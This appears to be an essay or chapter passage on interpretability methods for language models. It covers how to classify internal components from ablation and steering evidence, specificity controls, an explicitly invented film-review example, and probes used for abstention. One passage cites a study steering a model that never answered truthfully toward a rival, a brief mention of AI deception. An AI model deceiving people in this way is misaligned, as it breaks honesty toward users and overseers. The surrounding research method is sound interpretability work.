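The gate computes the same function in every row. On prompts where b is 1, changing a from 0 to 1 always changes the output from 0 to 1, whatever the value of p. If b is a property of the prompt, a researcher whose prompts rarely have that property will find that a has little effect, while one whose prompts nearly always have it will find that a is close to a full controller. The mix of test prompts can therefore change how a appears to be classified, even when the model stays the same.

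Jansma finds a similar dependence in cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to their neighbours. In one of them, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Under this same rule, setting one neighbour gives some control over the cell's average value when the row starts with a single 1, but not when it starts with random values.

This decomposition is more useful for thinking about interactions than as a routine test of components. It ignores the sign of an effect, and its formula for redundancy is one of several choices. The number of parts grows so quickly with the number of variables that Jansma limits the method to about five variables. Most importantly, the researcher has to know what b is, which is usually the hard part in a language model.

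Removing a component can reveal its part in an AND gate when adding it does not, as in the earlier example of swapping. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to sort the connections in language-model circuits (the parts of a model that carry out a task) into AND gates, OR gates and simple sums. They search for connections both by corrupting activations in a working run and by restoring activations in a corrupted run. Connections found only by corrupting activations are candidates for AND gates, although simple sums can be misclassified if one search selects connections more strictly than the other.

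When a component's effect may depend on context, the most informative test is to remove it on prompts where that context is present. Adding it to prompts that lack the context may do nothing even if the model relies on it elsewhere. In the circuits that Chen and colleagues examined, AND gates often connected paths for different functions that the task needed, so an AND gate can be an ordinary part of how a model performs a task.

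### Mechanisms that work only in their proper context

A component whose effect depends on the prompt can still be a controller, and the induction head from the first example of ablation is the clearest case. On text without repetition, it has nothing useful to copy, so removing it may make little difference, but that doesn't make it a readout. Mazaheri's attention block is similar in that it carried far more language information when the question required it.

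Models may also use different mechanisms for prompts that look like versions of one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created variants of four tasks by changing features such as the grammar, the difficulty or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. They also resampled the test prompts repeatedly, and counted a drop as a failure only if it was larger than the variation between samples.

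In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. One task asked which object was in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object. A component of that circuit could look weak on eighth-object questions because the model handles them partly by other means.

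An average over all the prompts would not reveal this. When Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed arithmetic with the box task, they obtained a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the mixed circuit had combined parts of two mechanisms, and no drop in performance revealed this.

The evidence for separate mechanisms within a task is weaker. Only 7 of the 136 pairs failed in both directions, and even their circuits had a typical overlap of 0.45, where 1 means identical connections. The 86 pairs that failed in only one direction may be cases where one mechanism contains the other. These tests also concern whole circuits, so they do not show how much any single component's effect changes between variants.

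*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studies the task of choosing between two names and groups prompts by the signals that pass between components. The prompts cluster first by sentence template, then by language within each template. A component used in several versions of the task can therefore carry different signals in each.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes attention heads that play the same role whether a prompt explains a task or gives examples of it. One head in Llama-3.1-8B promotes words related to "cities" for both kinds of prompt when the task is to name a country's capital. When the task is to name a product's maker, it promotes words related to "companies". The head's effect is therefore prompt-dependent if the prompts being compared set different tasks, but not if they present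 the same task in different ways.

A component can also play a real role in a computation even when copying its activation into another prompt doesn't transfer that computation. Quirke removed five attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B, which lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's original activation on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. But copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not transfer the operation. The copy raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while a control copy from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338.

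The head's activation seems to carry general information about its prompt, with no separate instruction that could be transferred to another prompt. The model may still need that information to answer the original question. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of 15 model-task combinations, and does not claim that transferable states are absent elsewhere.

If a controller is allowed to work on only some prompts, a researcher could call any component a controller by counting only the prompts on which it happened to work. The researcher therefore has to define the condition, such as "the text contains a repeated sequence", without referring to the effect, and then test it on new prompts. Editing a prompt so that only this condition changes should switch the effect on or off. When the condition holds, the component should also have a larger effect than matched controls. If the claim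 is that the model normally uses the component, removing it in these cases should impair the unsteered behaviour.

The sorting effect meets the first of these requirements because a clear condition, that the list begins with its largest number, predicts where reversals occur. But a random neuron also amplified the effect, and most of the other changes were disruption, which counts against calling any of those neurons a controller. A neuron that reversed only lists of this kind, while matched random neurons left them in ascending order, would be a reasonable candidate for a conditional mechanism.

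## Deciding the classification from mixed evidence

Few components fit one row of the verdict table exactly. Adding a direction may have a large effect on some prompts and none on others, while removing it may have almost no effect. A made-up example shows how to reach a verdict from such results.

### An invented film-review direction

Suppose a direction at layer 10 indicates whether a film review is favourable, and a probe can read it on new reviews. The endpoint is the log-odds of "yes" when the model is asked whether the critic liked the film. It is 4.0 higher on favourable reviews than on unfavourable ones. Before intervening, the researcher decides that effects smaller than 0.4, a tenth of this difference, do not matter.

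Addition raises the direction on unfavourable reviews to its average value on favourable ones. Removal makes the opposite change on favourable reviews. The unfavourable reviews come with a remark that the critic probably loved the film (inviting), no remark (neutral), or a remark that the critic probably hated it (opposing), in equal numbers. All the results are invented:

| Test | Change in log-odds | 95% interval | Share of the natural difference |
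|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, inviting prompts | +2.2 | 1.9 to 2.5 | 55% |
| Addition, neutral prompts | +0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Addition, opposing prompts | 0.0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0% |
| Addition, average | +0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 22.5% |
| Removal | −0.2 | −0.4 to 0.0 | 5% |
| Random directions of the same length | Within 0.1 of zero | | At most 2.5% |

These results support calling the direction a prompt-dependent partial controller. Its effect on inviting prompts is at least 1.9, almost five times the smallest effect that matters, and random directions do almost nothing, so it is more than a readout. But adding it does nothing on opposing prompts and removing it has little effect, so it isn't a full controller.

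The classification should not rest on the average of 22.5% because, as with the AND gate, the average depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of the prompts were opposing and the rest were split equally, the average would be about 7%.

The removal result is less secure than it looks. Its 90% interval runs from about −0.37 to −0.03, so the effect just passes the test for being negligible and would fail with a threshold of 0.3. The average could also hide a larger effect, since −0.6 on inviting prompts and zero on the others would average −0.2. The researcher therefore has to test removal separately with each kind of remark.

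Other explanations also fit the results. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, so that removing one copy changes little. Adding the direction may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes a similar mismatch in the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system. Activating it can be enough to retrieve a memory, although several studies have argued that retrieval does not require it.

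The researcher may also have chosen a poor direction for the right variable. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compares several directions for making Llama-3.1-70B use tools less often. A probe separated the two relevant kinds of activation perfectly, but steering along its direction left an average of 1.235 tool uses, compared with 0.235 for the mean-difference direction and 1.680 for a random one. A better film-review direction might also work on neutral and opposing prompts.

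The researcher should next test a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels. This takes only one more run of the same experiment and could overturn the verdict, because a comparison with random directions does not test whether the fitting procedure itself finds influential directions. If the film-review direction passes, the researcher should remove it together with other components that carry the same information.

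### Changing one result at a time

Suppose random directions also raise the log-odds, by 0.8 on average. The film-review direction still has an effect of 0.9, but random directions now reproduce 89% of it. The verdict changes to undetermined rather than readout, because the film-review direction could still have a specific effect on some prompts.

The average alone cannot show whether it does. Two patterns of random effects would both average 0.8:

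| Prompts | Film-review direction | Random directions, equal effects | Random directions, similar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Opposing | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

If random directions have the same effect on all prompts, the film-review direction's effect on inviting prompts still exceeds theirs by 1.4, and it may be a partial controller there. If random directions also have larger effects on inviting prompts, those prompts are just easy to disturb, like the lists in the sorting experiment that began with their largest number.

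A result can still hold when a random direction also has some effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with a random direction at one strength lowered the share of outputs in a "social" category by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, the tested direction at the same strength raised the share by 23.7 points with one sign and lowered it by 17.8 with the other. The effect of a general disturbance would not reverse when the sign is flipped.

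The comparison also affects which sign looks stronger. Compared with no steering, the same two effects are about +17.1 and −24.4, so the negative effect is now the larger one. The study used only one random direction, too few to show the effect of a typical one.

Suppose the original results also showed that removing the film-review direction together with three similar components lowers the log-odds by 3.0, while removing each of the four alone lowers it by only 0.2. The separate effects add up to just 0.8, so the direction looks like a redundant partial controller, and the group as a whole may be a controller.

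The researcher also has to remove the other three components while leaving the film-review direction in place. If this lowers the log-odds by only 0.7, the direction was compensating for most of their loss, and removing it too lowers the log-odds by another 2.3. If removing the other three lowers the log-odds by 3.0, removing the direction as well has no further effect, and the joint result is no evidence about it. Removing four random components should also lower the log-odds much less than removing these four.

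Neuroscientists have found this kind of redundancy in the control of eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only temporary problems in animals, while damage to both causes lasting ones.

Finally, suppose the original estimates stay the same but every interval extends 2.5 in each direction. The effect on inviting prompts could be anywhere from −0.3 to 4.7, and the effect of removal anywhere from −2.7 to 2.3. Every interval includes both zero and effects that matter, so the verdict is undetermined. Narrowing the intervals to 0.3 on each side would take about 70 times as many prompts.

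None of these changes makes the direction a readout, because none of them shows that its effects are negligible.

### What positive and negative results support

Eftekharizadeh proposes different rules for positive and negative results. A positive result supports a causal claim only if it passes a specificity control, which applies the same intervention without the identity of the variable being tested. A negative result supports only the conclusion "not established", since the model might use the variable in a way the test did not cover.

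The measure of specificity is the share of the effect that the control reproduces:

R = |effect of the control| / |effect of the tested direction|

Eftekharizadeh requires the upper 95% limit of R to be below 0.50. The control's effect must also be close to zero, with its whole 95% interval inside ±10% of the effect of actually changing the variable. Before applying either rule, the researcher checks that the tested direction has an effect distinguishable from zero, since otherwise the denominator of R could be zero.

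In the invented example, the original random effects are at most 0.1, so R for the average effect is at most about 0.11, and the random effects are at most 2.5% of the natural difference. Random effects of 0.8 would fail both rules, because R would be 0.89 and the effects would be 20% of the natural difference.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares its steering directions with three controls: random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions with equal side effects, measured by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Across 109 steering settings, the tested directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's behavioural scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. According to the study, a direction with a specific effect is not necessarily the model's only representation of the behaviour.

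Passing a control is weaker evidence if the control edit changed the activation less than the tested edit did. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, which may be large for one direction and tiny for another. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of each edit. One model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the specificity rules when the intervention replaced the value along the tested direction. But that edit was about three times as large as the scrambled-label edit and twelve times as large as the random one, so its size could explain the result.

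The effect in Llama-3.2-1B was also only 0.05% of the effect of changing the variable itself, which would be negligible by the standard of the invented example. Eftekharizadeh's rules limit the size of the control's effect but set no minimum for the tested direction. They can show that an effect is specific, but classifying a component also requires the effect to be large enough to matter.

A mismatch in push size can also make a weak result more convincing. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) scales each push by how much activations normally vary along its direction, which made the pushes along its empathy directions longer than those along random ones. The empathy pushes still shifted empathy scores only partially at most, and this weak effect can't be explained by their being shorter than the random pushes.

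Failing a specificity control leaves a component undetermined. It does not make the component a readout.

### When results point in different directions

Some conflicts between results have a reasonable default:

| Conflict | How to resolve it |
|---|---|
| A probe succeeds, but interventions do nothing | Go by the interventions, since decoding usually succeeds under every verdict |
| The component beats random directions but not scrambled-label ones | Go by the scrambled labels, which test an explanation that random directions cannot |
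| Addition works, but removal does not | Keep both results and test joint removal |
| Copying the whole activation works, but steering one direction does not | The site matters, but the direction's role is unsettled |
| The effect appears in development data but not in new data | Go by the new data |

Eftekharizadeh's results include an example of the last conflict. Erasing the tested direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of +0.0018 on the data used to settle the design, with an interval that excluded zero, but on the test data the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

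A negative result deserves weight only if the measured outcome could have changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a model that never answered truthfully on trials involving a rival, and found no truthful answers in 1,000 steered trials. This rules out an increase of more than 0.3 percentage points, but the experiment could not have detected a decrease because the rate was already zero.

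When the evidence conflicts and nothing resolves it, the classification depends on the default. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) considers a learning agent that observes two variables that always change together. The agent's action might change the first variable, which then sets the second, or the reverse. By default, any variable that a formula can predict from the others counts as a possible readout, and the agent does not treat it as a direct target of its actions until an intervention separates the pair.

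Treating an untested component as a readout by default suits an agent that wants to avoid learning false causes. With a language model, it could lead a developer to ignore a component that affects safety, so "undetermined" is the better default.

Researchers also need to choose the default before they see the results. Xun wrote an "indeterminate" branch into the decision rules for the Pythia study. If a test failed, the rules prohibited lowering the threshold, switching to another measure, or claiming to have found a law.

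### Knowing that a component matters without knowing its role

Even a clear partial controller may not do what its label suggests. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from birdsong to argue that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it computes.

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) used a drug to silence a brain area called Nif in adult zebra finches. The birds' songs became variable and unstructured, like those of young birds just starting to learn. But other birds with permanent damage to Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. They had not practised in between, so relearning cannot explain the recovery.

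The explanation seems to lie in HVC, which receives input from Nif and controls the timing of song. Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC fell sharply, then recovered within hours, and the song returned to normal by the second day. HVC apparently depended on its usual level of input but could produce the song without any information from Nif.

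Otchy and colleagues call a brain area "permissive" if a behaviour depends on its activity but not on the information it carries. An "instructive" area supplies information or computation that the behaviour depends on and that is not available elsewhere. Silencing either kind of area can disrupt the behaviour equally badly.

A language model's weights don't change while it runs, so it cannot recover over several days as HVC did. But ablating a neuron with different replacement values can separate a similar pair of roles. If setting the neuron to zero does a lot of damage and setting it to its average does little, the model depends mostly on the neuron's usual level rather than on the information it carries.

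Recovery does not prove that an area is permissive, because another area may have taken over. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tested for this in 13 mice that had to detect faint visual patterns. Silencing the primary visual cortex on some trials severely impaired the mice. When the silencing lasted for whole sessions, their performance had largely recovered by the first full day. After six days, silencing it on only some trials impaired the mice again.

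If the visual cortex had only been permissive, other areas should have adjusted to its absence and the mice should have coped. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the mice normally rely on this area but can use another when it is unavailable. The adjustment might have worn off between sessions, but the mice performed no worse at the start of each full-session test than at the end of the previous one. The sequence of tests gives good evidence for an instructive role, which silencing the area on some trials could not provide by itself.

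Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then testing predictions that would fail if it did something else. The invented film-review direction might represent a favourable review, or it might just make the model more willing to answer "yes". Both explanations fit all the results so far. Changing the question to "Did the critic dislike the film?" should distinguish them. The direction should now make "yes" less likely if it represents a favourable review, but still make it more likely if it increases the model's general willingness to say "yes".

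Removing two model components together can reveal redundancy, but showing that one restores the other requires measuring the disrupted component after the intervention. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a motor area that holds a mouse's plan for its next movement in both halves of the brain. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. So besides each half storing the plan, one half could restore it in the other.

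### Types, degrees or named interventions

Researchers disagree about whether to classify components at all. They could instead report how strongly each component affects the behaviour, or state only what happened under a particular intervention.

Hongliang Liu, who studied the arithmetic and language neurons, calls the success of single-neuron steering "typed, not scalar". The best argument for types is that components with equal effects can behave differently in the next experiment. Silencing a brain area temporarily can have the same effect whether the area is permissive or instructive, but a permanent lesion may not. Two directions in a model might both raise the log-odds by 0.9 when added and lower it by 0.2 when removed, though only one of them has duplicates. A developer who wants to delete the information needs to know whether the direction has duplicates.

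Types also need cut-offs, which can put two almost identical components in different categories. A graded report avoids this. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a causal relationship is more useful for control the more it persists as background conditions change. Usefulness for control is therefore a matter of degree. The figures 2.2, 0.5 and 0.0 show how the effect of the film-review direction fades as the prompt becomes less favourable to it, a pattern that the label "partial controller" leaves out.

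*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) takes an extreme example of dependence on background conditions from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a strong reference letter that gets a candidate a job. The runner-up goes to a second university instead, which displaces another candidate to a third. That candidate meets a partner there, and they have a child who later dies. The letter is a cause of the death, but only because of an elaborate set of circumstances, and putting it in the same category as a more direct cause would hide this difference.

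A single graded score can hide differences too. Xun's "write-in" score divides the effect of a push along a direction by how strongly the model expresses the variable along that direction, so the score can change during training even if the effect does not. Reporting separate effects for different prompts and interventions is more informative.

Stating only the effect of a named intervention requires the fewest assumptions. Barez and colleagues define an average effect that makes the necessary details explicit:

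s(S, B) = average over prompts x in B of [M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S set to h)]

S is the component, B the set of prompts, M the endpoint and h the replacement value. Changing any of them gives a different quantity. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly treats a reported effect as an average over a stated population of intervention tests. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that a claim should specify its estimand and its class of interventions.

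The statement "Adding this direction raised the log-odds by 2.2 on these inviting prompts" will remain true even if later work reclassifies the direction. But it isn't enough for someone deciding whether to deploy the intervention, who needs to predict its effect on other prompts.

Reporting measurements and classifying the component are compatible, as long as the label does not replace them. A paper can report each intervention and its effects on different prompts, then add a label as a prediction about tests that nobody has run. For example, calling a component a "redundant partial controller" predicts that removing it together with the components that share its role will have a large effect. A label that predicts nothing beyond the existing results adds little and can be left out.

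### What each verdict permits

A verdict mainly limits how a developer can change the model and what a researcher can claim about its answers:

| Verdict | Steering or editing | Explaining an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Reasonable within the tested prompts and doses | The component can count as a cause, but its role needs a separate test |
| Partial controller: one-directional | Only in the direction that works | Only if the model normally makes changes in that direction |
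| Partial controller: prompt-dependent | Only where the condition holds | Only on those prompts |
| Partial controller: redundant | Adding it may work, but deleting the information requires removing the group | The group may be a cause even when removing one component changes nothing |
| Readout | Choose another component | It cannot count as a cause of that behaviour |
| Undetermined | Only as a further experiment | No causal claim |

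Any of these components may still be useful as a monitor, whatever its causal role. A study of medical questions gives an example.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Ming Liu (2026) studied errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on questions it usually answered correctly. A probe distinguished these from the model's other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. The signal was weak but clearly above chance.

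Ming Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 configurations of fixed linear steering on 1,273 test questions. Steering with directions for particular kinds of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to +2.0, just inside the 2.5-point margin Liu had set in advance. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions Liu checked, so it was not simply too weak to affect the model. A direction shared by all the kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

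Ming Liu also calculates that, if the true effect were at least 2.5 points, the chance of seeing no improvement in all 29 configurations would be less than one in a thousand trillion. That probability is far too low if the calculation treats the configurations as independent tests, because they used the same questions and many similar directions. The equivalence test is better evidence, but it covers only one configuration.

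The direction does not look like a clean readout, because erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The 95% interval for the loss, calculated from the numbers of answers that improved and worsened, is roughly 0.9 to 6.3 points, so the loss is probably real but could be smaller than the 2.5-point margin.

Erasing the direction set its value to zero instead of its average, and may have changed the activation more than erasing a random direction did. The model may need that value to be near its average without using it to choose the correct answer. The direction is therefore best classified as undetermined.

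A small neural network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so changing the activations can probably correct some errors. The p-value was 0.025, but the study included dozens of other tests, so the result needs repeating.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with a different signal. In small evaluations, a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be correct, but seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including three trained ones, changed the outputs without improving them as intended.

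The activations were still useful for deciding when the medical model should abstain. Ming Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct after the model had written it. On the test questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five standard uncertainty measures. When the model kept only the 60% of answers that the probe rated most likely to be correct, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

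This is a modest gain for declining 40% of the questions. A majority vote over ten sampled answers reached 72.7% on all the questions, but took ten times as much generation. The probe would suit a system that can generate only one answer per question and can send doubtful cases to a person.
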